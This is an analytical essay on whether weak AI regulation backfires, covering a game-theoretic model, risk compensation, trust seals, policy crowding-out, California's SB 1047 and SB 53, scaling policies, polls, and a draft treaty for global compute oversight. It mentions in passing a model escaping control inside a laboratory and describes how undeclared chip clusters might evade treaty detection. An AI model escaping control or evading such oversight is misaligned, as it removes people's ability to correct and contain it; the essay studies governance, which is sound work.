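Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring is possible in a wide class of games, including ones with performance as well as safety. Write α for performance and β for safety. For each company, *c*_αα and *c*_ββ are the costs of working on each alone, *c*_αβ measures how much work on one raises the cost of the other, and *r*_α and *r*_β are the revenues they bring in. If both companies satisfy

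*c*_αβ < min(√(*c*_αα*c*_ββ), *c*_αα*r*_β/*r*_α, *c*_ββ*r*_α/*r*_β)

then some floor on the specialist, slightly below the safety level the companies would reach unregulated, makes the product less safe. The condition looks forbidding, but it ensures that both companies would put some effort into both safety and performance without any rule. Had they put nothing into safety, the developer would have nothing to withdraw. A second theorem says that floors slightly *above* the unregulated levels, on both companies, raise both companies' profits as well as safety. It needs a somewhat stricter condition, which excludes cases where safety and performance strongly reinforce each other.

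A rule can still backfire when the companies negotiate the revenue split. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game, varying the two floors and the split, and let the companies choose a split after learning the rule. Some rules backfired under each of the three standard definitions of a fair or efficient bargain that they tried.

A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because any product that reaches the market must meet it and is therefore at least as safe as it would have been without the rule. The proof doesn't account for what customers do if the rule drives the product off the market. They might go without, or switch to something worse that the rule doesn't cover.

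"Weak" therefore refers only to a floor no higher than what companies would do anyway, not to a rule that is vague, voluntary or badly enforced. Yildirim (2026), a news report on the paper's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, is headlined *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. The headline is much broader than the paper's result. In the model, some weak floors on the specialist have no effect, and a floor on the developer alone never backfires.

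### Harm without false security

In the model, the developer cuts back on safety work because the law has made the specialist pay for it. Nobody is deceived, since both companies know the rule and the exact safety of the product, and revenue depends on actual safety, as if customers could see it too. The specialist does the required work, so this is not symbolic compliance. It is also not risk compensation, because nobody takes more risk from feeling protected.

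With the floor at 0.49, the specialist adds 0.24 more than before and the developer adds 0.25 less, so the rule's side effect outweighs its direct benefit. The developer does less because it calculates that it can save by doing so, not because it has become less cautious. The model therefore supports the claim that weak rules can do harm, but offers no evidence that they do it through reassurance. The outcome would be the same if the regulator told everyone exactly how weak its rule was. Extending the duty to the developer would help.

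### How much depends on the assumptions

Laufer and colleagues' game treats safety as a single number, so a unit added by the specialist is as good as a unit added by the developer. This is reasonable for some faults, such as wrong dosages, which a medical software company can test for at least as well as the developer can. But as Laufer points out, the company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model. He and his colleagues also acknowledge that adapting a model can damage its safeguards, a possibility their game rules out.

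Some harm happens before any specialist is involved. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress that the cyberattacks of summer 2026 came from models that companies were still developing and testing. The game scores only a finished product on the market, so it is of little use for understanding a model that escapes control inside a laboratory.

The game assumes perfect enforcement, and weaker enforcement can make safety higher or lower. If everyone knows that the regulator never checks, the floor of 0.49 has no effect and safety stays at 0.5. If the developer counts on the specialist to comply but the specialist gets away with ignoring the rule, the developer adds nothing and safety falls to the 0.25 that the specialist usually adds. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to worry that the specialist would ignore the rule. Its model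 predicts that companies deploying AI will check less as they pay for a smaller share of the damage, and lax enforcement is one of the things that reduces that share.

Unlike real companies, the players also know everything that matters. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can see little of its supply chain because it has no contract with the firms there. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that no single company in the chain has complete information about how the system works.

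The developer's trick depends on the specialist noticing the gap and filling it. Suppose the developer secretly adds nothing. The specialist, expecting the usual model, adds 0.25 and believes the product is at 0.5 when it is at 0.25. If customers can tell, revenue falls and the developer earns 0.125, so the secret cut doesn't pay. If they can't tell, the developer earns 0.25 and would want to cut with or without a rule. The second case does involve false security, but hidden quality causes it, and requiring the developer to disclose its safety work might be a good remedy.

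Laufer and colleagues prove their theorems for one specialist, but a real developer supplies many. With two identical specialists and the same costs, each product would have a safety level of 0.75 without regulation. A safety floor of 0.74 on one of them would lead the developer to halve its own contribution from 0.5 to 0.25. The regulated product would then fall to 0.74 and the unregulated one to 0.5. With ten specialists, the same kind of floor on one would lower the other nine products only from 2.75 to 2.5, a proportionally much smaller drop. A rule for a minor sector is therefore unlikely to change a frontier developer's behaviour much, while a rule for its biggest market could affect products in all its other markets.

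### A later model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer selling access to several competing companies and finds that a minimum safety level for either the developer or its customers never reduces total investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to that model's simplified cost formula and its lack of direct competition and bargaining over fees.

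In Tsoy's model, safety work means collecting training data that makes accidents rarer, and accidents cost the downstream companies money. Each company aims for a certain total amount of safety and voluntarily makes up the difference if the developer supplies less. A legal minimum below that target therefore gives the developer no new way to shift work to them. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whether the model is good or bad, and only the law makes it fill the gap. Tsoy's companies also negotiate the developer's fees after it has invested, so it can charge them less if it leaves them more work.

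In Tsoy's model, a floor below the target achieves nothing, so his result does not support weak rules in general. Strict rules in the model raise safety but cut profits, and may drive the developer out of the market. He too assumes perfect enforcement, and he deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

Rules can weaken investment in other ways. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) study benefits to consumers rather than safety. They find that policies that lower AI product prices can discourage companies from improving the models they adapt, leaving consumers no better off unless computing or data preparation is expensive. Side effects along the supply chain are therefore a general concern, but their direction depends on details that a short law may not mention.

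### Looking for the effect in practice

Few current laws match the pattern that backfires. Laufer writes that the model is "not a measure of any existing law" and notes that the EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and the companies that build on their models. Most of the high-risk duties have been postponed, so the European rules now in force fall more heavily on developers, which is the safer side to start from if Laufer's model is right. California's SB 53 also targets developers. New York's hiring law does target the companies that use AI tools, but it sets no minimum score for a developer to rely on. Medical software in the United States may be a closer match, because the maker of a medical device has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, while no federal law sets a minimum safety level for the general-purpose AI model inside it. But that rule could backfire only if it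 were weak in the narrow sense Laufer's model uses, and nobody knows what safety level the companies would choose without it.

Nobody appears to have tested the backfiring effect on real AI companies. Laufer and colleagues call it "prohibitive" to assess each regulatory option empirically, and a full test would need figures on developers' safety spending before and after a downstream rule. A smaller study could help to choose between the two accounts. When a developer releases a model with weaker safeguards, researchers could check whether the companies building on it add more of their own where no law requires it. If they usually do, Tsoy's account is closer to the truth and weak rules are probably useless rather than harmful. If they don't, a floor aimed only at those companies could do real damage.

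## Whether early rules weaken vigilance and demand for stronger ones

Caution doesn't drop in the backfiring model, so the claim that rules make people less cautious needs separate evidence. The people who build or use AI could relax, and so could the voters and politicians who might otherwise push for stronger rules. Evidence about one group is a poor guide to the other, because a voter can be very worried about AI and still send off a chatbot's answer without reading it.

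### What drivers did when cars became safer

The classic evidence about users comes from cars. From the mid-1960s the US government required manufacturers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict later US road deaths without the new rules, and found that the actual number was about the same. Fewer people died inside cars than he predicted, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. He attributed this to risk compensation, in which drivers who feel better protected take more risks.

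If Peltzman was right, the loss of caution *c* was about equal to the direct benefit *d*, so the car rules neither raised nor lowered total harm much, but moved some of it from people in cars to people on foot. For AI, that shift is more worrying than the lack of overall benefit, because most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in how carefully a developer works.

Later researchers have usually found a smaller offset. Robert Crandall and John Graham studied the same car rules in 1984 with more years of data. They found some risk compensation but concluded that the rules had still saved lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat-belt use and road deaths across the American states. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. Mahsa Esmaeilikia and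 colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets in 2019, of which 18 did not support risk compensation and only two clearly did.

Antilock brakes seem to have made some drivers less careful. A Munich taxi company ran otherwise identical cabs with and without them, and over three years the two groups had accidents at about the same rate. Observers, who rode along without telling the drivers what they were recording, noted that drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

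James Hedlund, a road safety researcher who reviewed this literature in 2000, thought risk compensation was more likely when people notice a safety measure, when it changes how the activity feels, and when they have something to gain from taking more risk and are free to do so. Drivers feel antilock brakes at every hard stop, and a taxi driver earns more by arriving sooner. By these criteria, ordinary chatbot users should hardly react to California's SB 53, because few of them will have heard of it. Frontier developers notice every safety rule, have a strong commercial reason to go faster, and largely set their own pace. If AI rules cause risk compensation, it is therefore most likely inside the companies, where outsiders have the most trouble measuring it.

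*Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, compares AI rules to the laws that made a man with a red flag walk ahead of early motor vehicles. The post argues that people had no need to learn how to behave around fast cars while he warned them, but badly needed that skill once governments relaxed the rules. AEI fears that AI rules will guard against familiar risks, miss new ones and discourage people from adapting.

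The historical example is weaker than the idea it is meant to support. Britain passed its red-flag law in 1865 for steam engines and freed light vehicles from such restrictions in 1896, when the country had only a handful of motor cars, so pedestrians had little traffic to learn from. The post doesn't compare accidents in places with and without the flag. But people do learn from small mishaps, and a rule that hides them could leave users naive. This is a fair worry about chatbots that give bad advice. It is a much weaker objection for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because society can't safely learn about that danger by trial and error.

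### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

Safety rules often produce a badge or certificate, and people may relax when they see one. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman (2009) tested how reliable one such badge was. It came from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, which charged websites to display its logo. Edelman checked roughly half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up for each site's emails, installed its downloads on a test machine and looked for spam and spyware.

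Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 failed, or 5.4%. Of the sites without it, 2.5% failed. A seal is informative only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

and here the inequality ran the wrong way. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the logo.

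Economists call this adverse selection. A dubious site gains more from a badge of honesty than a famous one does, and TRUSTe relied largely on sites to describe their own practices. From January 2003 onwards it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman also checked old membership lists and found that none of the 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Later members could use the trust that the early, reputable members had built.

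TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to change something first. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not forbid heavy emailing or advertising software, so a site could honestly earn the seal and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, thought this hardly mattered because visitors took the logo as a sign of general good behaviour. In 2014 TRUSTe settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

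A competing seal from BBBOnLine did better, with only three failures among 287 sites. Three failures are too few for much confidence in that result, but BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. It also had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. An AI certifier could easily face the same choice between careful checks and wide coverage.

Edelman measured websites, not their visitors, so his study shows that a seal can mislead but not how many people it misled. His evidence on visitors is indirect, since it rests on the fact that hundreds of companies kept paying for the seal and could have tested whether it brought in customers.

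Other voluntary schemes have worked. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, a private environmental standard, improved their compliance with the law. In another programme, more than 1,200 companies pledged to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators rewarded the participants with lighter scrutiny and that pollution still fell, so the loss of vigilance seems to have been worthwhile.

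### Labels, laws and trust in AI

Researchers have begun to study whether labels affect users of AI in the same way. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about low-stakes and high-stakes uses. A certification label raised people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. In a preregistered online experiment reported in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals had no general effect on trust, though they did raise it among participants who trusted the issuing body.

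Laws may affect trust in AI more than labels do. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries and found that confidence in existing laws and safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. This is a correlation, and some people may just be inclined to trust both institutions and technology. None of the three teams compared a safe system with an unsafe one, so their results can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. If trust rose equally for both, users of the unsafe system would have a false sense of security.

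The best measurement of that problem comes from a study of warnings on news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people which headlines they would share. With no warnings, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. They seem to have assumed that somebody had checked the headlines without warnings.

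This gives a rough sense of how wide a partial safeguard has to be. If a share *p* of false headlines carries a warning, overall sharing falls only when

16.1*p* + 36.2(1 − *p*) < 29.8

or when *p* is above about 32%. The sum assumes that the side effect stays the same size however few warnings there are, which is probably too pessimistic. Still, the lesson carries over fairly naturally to a law that covers some AI models and not others. The direct benefit grows with coverage, while the false reassurance falls on whatever the law leaves out.

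Complacency can also affect the organisations that buy AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. He argued that people are generally bad at catching them, and that requiring oversight gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed tools. Many experiments support the first claim. The second is a reasonable inference about agencies' motives, but he did not measure whether the policies led agencies to buy more flawed tools.

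### How a mild policy can crowd out a strong one

Political complacency is easier to study in an experiment, because researchers can ask people which policies they would support. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six such experiments for *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). The strong policy was usually a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions. The mild one was a nudge, a measure that steers people without limiting their choices. Electricity companies would enroll customers in renewable energy by default and let them opt out.

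Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the simplest version, half of them could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Because this second group could choose both, the nudge gave them no practical reason to drop the tax, but many dropped it anyway.

| Strong policy and comparison | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
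|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first study | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, larger repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| The costly tax again, with a green nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The costly tax, with an unrelated pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, varying which policy came first | 61% | 43% |
| Larger state pensions, varying which came first | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, among policy-school graduates | 76% | 59% |

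The pension comparison rules out a general reluctance to pass two policies at once, because people cut their support for the tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem. The graduates came from a public policy school, and more than half of them had worked on public policy, so expertise did little to prevent the effect. Some of the individual differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Pooling the environmental experiments, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but large enough to decide a close vote.

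In their last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the description of the nudge also explained that it would reduce emissions only slightly, support for the tax was 72%. Support for the nudge was only slightly lower with this explanation, at 79% compared with 82%. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes removed the effect about as well.

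So the crowding-out seems to come largely from a hope that the cheap measure will be enough. An AI law that its sponsors openly call a small first step might do very little to reduce support for a stronger one. But politicians seldom present their own laws that way. The European Commission's statement about the AI Act "guaranteeing" safety is much closer to the condition in which support for the tax fell.

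People made these hypothetical choices within minutes, and nobody had lived under either policy. In related research, Seth Werfel found in Japan in 2017 that reminding people of the energy they had already saved lowered their support for government action on climate change. But in a 2021 paper, Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded that a focus on personal behaviour "rarely hinders and can boost" support for climate policy. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, treats the conflict between personal action and policy support as a design problem and looks for measures that complement climate policy. The effect therefore occurs in some conditions, but not always.

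### When companies promise to behave

Much of AI governance resembles voluntary promises more than nudges. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The White House accord partly meets that condition, because its six signatories include most of the leading American developers.

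*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people, about 60% of whom initially wanted the state to intervene. Self-regulation by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it by much. The most dangerous weak measure is therefore one that looks convincing, with auditors and board committees, but has no one to enforce it.

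Dana and Nadler (2019) found the reverse effect in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which examined practices such as selling eggs from cage-free hens. When companies announced that they were adopting such a practice, public support for a law requiring it could rise, though the effect varied with people's politics. People may learn from the announcement that a problem exists and that solving it is affordable. Amodei's call for a slower pace could similarly raise support for regulation among voters who had never thought about recursive self-improvement.

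It is unclear whether any of this changes what companies do. In a model by Egorov and Harstad (2017), companies facing an active regulator restrain themselves to head off public rules, which saves administrative costs but causes delay. However, after an experiment with 2,112 people, Kolcava (2022) concluded in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* that short-run shifts in public support were unlikely to restrain companies. If so, a temporary dip in support after an empty pledge might do little damage, because that support was putting little pressure on companies anyway.

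### First laws as stepping stones

The opposite view is that a weak first law makes a strong second one easier to pass. The first law creates an agency whose staff learn the subject and want better tools, and it produces data on where the law falls short. It can also create supporters, such as auditors who earn their living from it and companies that already comply and want rivals to bear the same costs.

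American air pollution law grew stronger in stages. The federal act of 1955 mainly paid for research, and Congress added limited powers in 1963 and national air quality standards in 1970. Climate policy offers examples as well, although in a crowding-out experiment a mild green policy reduced survey respondents' support for a carbon tax within minutes. In several countries, mild green policies came years before a carbon tax. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015) that governments had often adopted carbon pricing only after support for renewable energy had built up an industry that favoured it.

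Both findings can be true, since new industries take years to grow and an online experiment can't include them. But the historical cases have a serious weakness. Scholars who trace the history of strong laws will nearly always find weaker ones before them, because few countries start with their strictest rule. They are much less likely to study weak laws that were never followed by stronger ones.

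Privacy seals are one such case. According to Edelman, the companies behind TRUSTe had preferred private certification to the threat of FTC regulation, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed seals as an alternative to a comprehensive privacy law. Within a year the agency changed its mind and asked Congress to legislate, but Congress did not pass a comprehensive law. The seals were only part of the reason. They helped the industry get through the period when a law looked most likely, which had ended by the time the FTC lost confidence in them.

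A weak law can also block a stronger one without changing anyone's mind. If Congress passed a weak federal law that overrode state rules, California would lose the power to act, however alarmed its lawmakers were.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers a rough test of both theories. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. They would also have needed a way to switch off the models they controlled. The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee these requirements.

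In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) rejected the bill partly because he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised ones might become just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it might hold back innovation.

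Newsom's worry about model size has held up fairly well. By 2026, according to Kaplan, most new Claude models were below the bill's compute threshold. The headline experiment also gives some support to the idea that covering part of a problem makes the rest look safe. But this is a better argument for widening a law than for having none. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered in a post quoted by Legal Dive that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, attacked the governor's preference for regulating how people use AI. He argued that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it.

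Newsom's later actions make it hard to believe that false security was his decisive objection. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the vetoed bill's 10^26 threshold and focus on the largest developers, but dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement, the new board and the attorney general's power to act against an unreasonable risk before any harm. If a law that covers only the largest models misleads the public, a weaker law with the same limit should mislead them at least as much.

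Those who see early rules as stepping stones to stronger ones can point out that the failed bill kept attention on the subject. Newsom wrote that it had "magnified the conversation" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. SB 53 then gave legal protection to employees who report dangers, and from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents that developers report. New York passed its own frontier AI law in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's. Later legislators in either state will know more than those who voted in 2024.

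Yet California ended up with a weaker law than its legislature had first approved. SB 53 would have crowded out stronger regulation if it had replaced a stronger bill that could otherwise have passed, but Newsom had already vetoed that bill. The more plausible alternative to SB 53 was no law at all, and there is no sign so far that it has made state lawmakers lose interest in regulating AI. One year is too short to tell, and a better test will be whether California strengthens the law after the first few incident summaries.

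### The dispute over scaling policies

AI safety researchers had much the same argument over a company policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grew and not to go beyond certain levels until it had suitable safeguards. Other companies soon wrote similar documents.

Simeon Campos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, criticized Anthropic's scaling policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He wrote that companies in established industries state how much risk is acceptable and then show that they have stayed below that level. Anthropic's policy, he argued, did neither in a way that outsiders could check. Campos also thought the policy's name implied that continued scaling was responsible, and that policymakers might mistake a loose promise for a proper safety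 system.

Paul Christiano, whose organisation had helped develop the idea, replied to this kind of criticism in *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023). He thought these policies made effective regulation more likely, because they gave governments something concrete to build on, and wrote that he would have serious reservations about them if he believed they made it less likely. He did not regard them as a substitute for regulation. The two men agreed on a good deal, including that voluntary policies were not enough, but disagreed mainly about how other people would react to them.

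Three years later, each has been partly right. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and both the EU's code of practice and SB 53 now rely on such documents. This is good evidence for Christiano's prediction that governments would build on the idea. But SB 53 has the same main flaw, because developers still write their own promises. And in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Anyone who felt reassured by that commitment in 2023 was relying on a promise the company could withdraw.

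An early policy that leads to further regulation also influences what that regulation contains. If the first policy doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, the law that grows out of it may well not define one either. Crowding-out experiments don't measure this influence, because they test only whether people still support a second policy that the researchers have already designed.

### What the polls show

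Public worry about AI has not dropped as early rules arrived, as it should have if the rules had lulled people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said too fast.

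Earlier surveys found similar results. In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The differences between pollsters probably mean little, since Pew recorded 16% as unsure and other pollsters worded the question differently.

Demand for regulation has held up as well. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 American citizens, conducted between February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% thought regulation had not gone far enough. The questions differ too much to prove that demand rose, but a large fall is unlikely.

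The October figure is weaker evidence about complacency than it looks. AP-NORC finished its interviews on 28 September, the day before the White House accord, so the poll can't show whether the accord reassured anyone. Few respondents are likely to have known about SB 53, and a rule can't reassure people who have never heard of it. Their continued worry therefore doesn't show that people who know about a rule won't become complacent.

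Public worry also may not turn into political pressure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but that President Trump had resisted a slowdown because of competition with China. In the same survey, as Labow noted, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. If voters have no party to reward, politicians may be free to ignore them. Complacency may therefore do the most damage among the few hundred legislators, officials and executives who follow the details, a group that national polls hardly include.

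### What nobody has measured about AI

No published study appears to follow the whole sequence for AI, from a weak rule to a mistaken belief about safety to a loss of caution. The AI label experiments measure trust but not any later loss of caution. The crowding-out experiments mostly concern the environment, where people have known the main policies for decades and a strong measure costs them money directly. Licensing frontier developers would have no visible cost for most voters, so they might have less reason to favour a cheap alternative.

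A simple survey experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could randomly assign voters to three groups, telling the first about the White House accord, the second about the accord and that nobody can enforce it, and the third nothing. They would then ask all three whether the government should be able to block a dangerous model. If the climate results carry over, support should be lowest in the group told only about the accord. Running the same experiment on congressional staff would be harder but more useful.

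Researchers could test users' vigilance by giving them AI systems with known error rates, putting a government approval mark on some of the good ones and some of the bad ones, and counting the mistakes they catch. The mark does harm if users miss more errors in bad systems that carry it than in equally bad systems without it.

Evidence from inside the companies would be the most valuable and the hardest to get. Someone would have to record how many people and how much computing power each developer devoted to safety, and how often it delayed a model, before and after a new rule. Companies publish few of these figures in comparable form. Embedded evaluators could collect them if they started before the next law takes effect.

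## What strict global oversight of AI would involve

The obvious way to close most of the gaps in the rules described so far is to cover every country, count every large computer and monitor unreleased models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out what that would take in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty, from November 2025, would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI models. The team admits that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet, and treats most of its numbers as best guesses.

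### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other country. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend some meetings by invitation, but would have no vote on the council. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the records and set the detailed rules. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

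Rival governments might have reason to sign. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, explains why in a March 2026 essay. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the government has a strong reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the government may well prefer to hold back as well. That makes cooperation easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

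The draft would put several groups under watch:

| Who is watched | What is collected | Who holds it | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers planning a mid-sized training run | Code, training data, planned compute, copies of the model on request | The technical body, though inspectors may not take data away from the site | Inspectors can forbid the run |
| Owners of chip clusters | Location, type, number and serial numbers of chips | The technical body, in a register updated every 90 days | The state has to find the chips and move them to a declared site |
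| Chip factories | Output, sales, transfers and installation | The technical body | Production stops |
| Data-centre operators | Camera footage, power and network readings, lists of tasks run | The technical body | The chips are switched off |
| AI researchers | Interviews, current employer, reports of accidental discoveries | National agencies and the technical body | Penalties under national law |
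| States suspected of cheating | Satellite images, intelligence, informants' reports, inspectors' findings | The council and the states that gathered it | Sanctions, and in the last resort force |

The technical body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China without filtering it. Both countries would also use their intelligence agencies to run their own checks.

### How much computing the draft allows

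The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 operations, because nobody can recall published models.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's, and developers who cross those two thresholds only take on extra duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 operations, so training it again would be illegal. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

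To enforce the limits, the draft requires anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips at a declared site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip designed for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. At a realistic rate of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could easily carry out a run that should have had approval, but a banned run would be very slow.

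American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve a mid-sized training run in writing, so a company in Brazil training a modest language model would need permission from two foreign governments. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model began showing worrying abilities. The same body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even for runs large enough to be banned otherwise.

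### Why chips are easier to watch than ideas

Only a few companies can make the chips used in frontier AI. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs to print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' factories could follow nearly every new chip from production to a declared data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, so monitoring could become harder the longer governments wait.

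Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but non-members would normally be refused. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval, because a country might otherwise join, build factories and then leave. The council could also cap global yearly production of AI chips.

Chips already in use are harder to track, though large clusters can be detected by their power use. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. To find clusters that small, police would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and sting operations. Scher and colleagues estimate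 that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The draft treaty is inconsistent about how long it would take states to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The treaty text gives them 120 days. Under the schedule in an appendix, states would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years for the smallest. The appendix's schedule seems more realistic.

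Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve chatbot users, but large training runs would be impractical. Inspectors could repeat some declared tasks to check that the operator had described them honestly. The draft allows for switches that would let the council disable chips remotely, and chips that inspectors could not verify would have to stay off. Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive checks, which would make the treaty easier for governments to accept but might leave the most worrying sites less closely watched.

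This part of the draft is out of date. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. A treaty signed now would probably also have to check what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would require more invasive controls.

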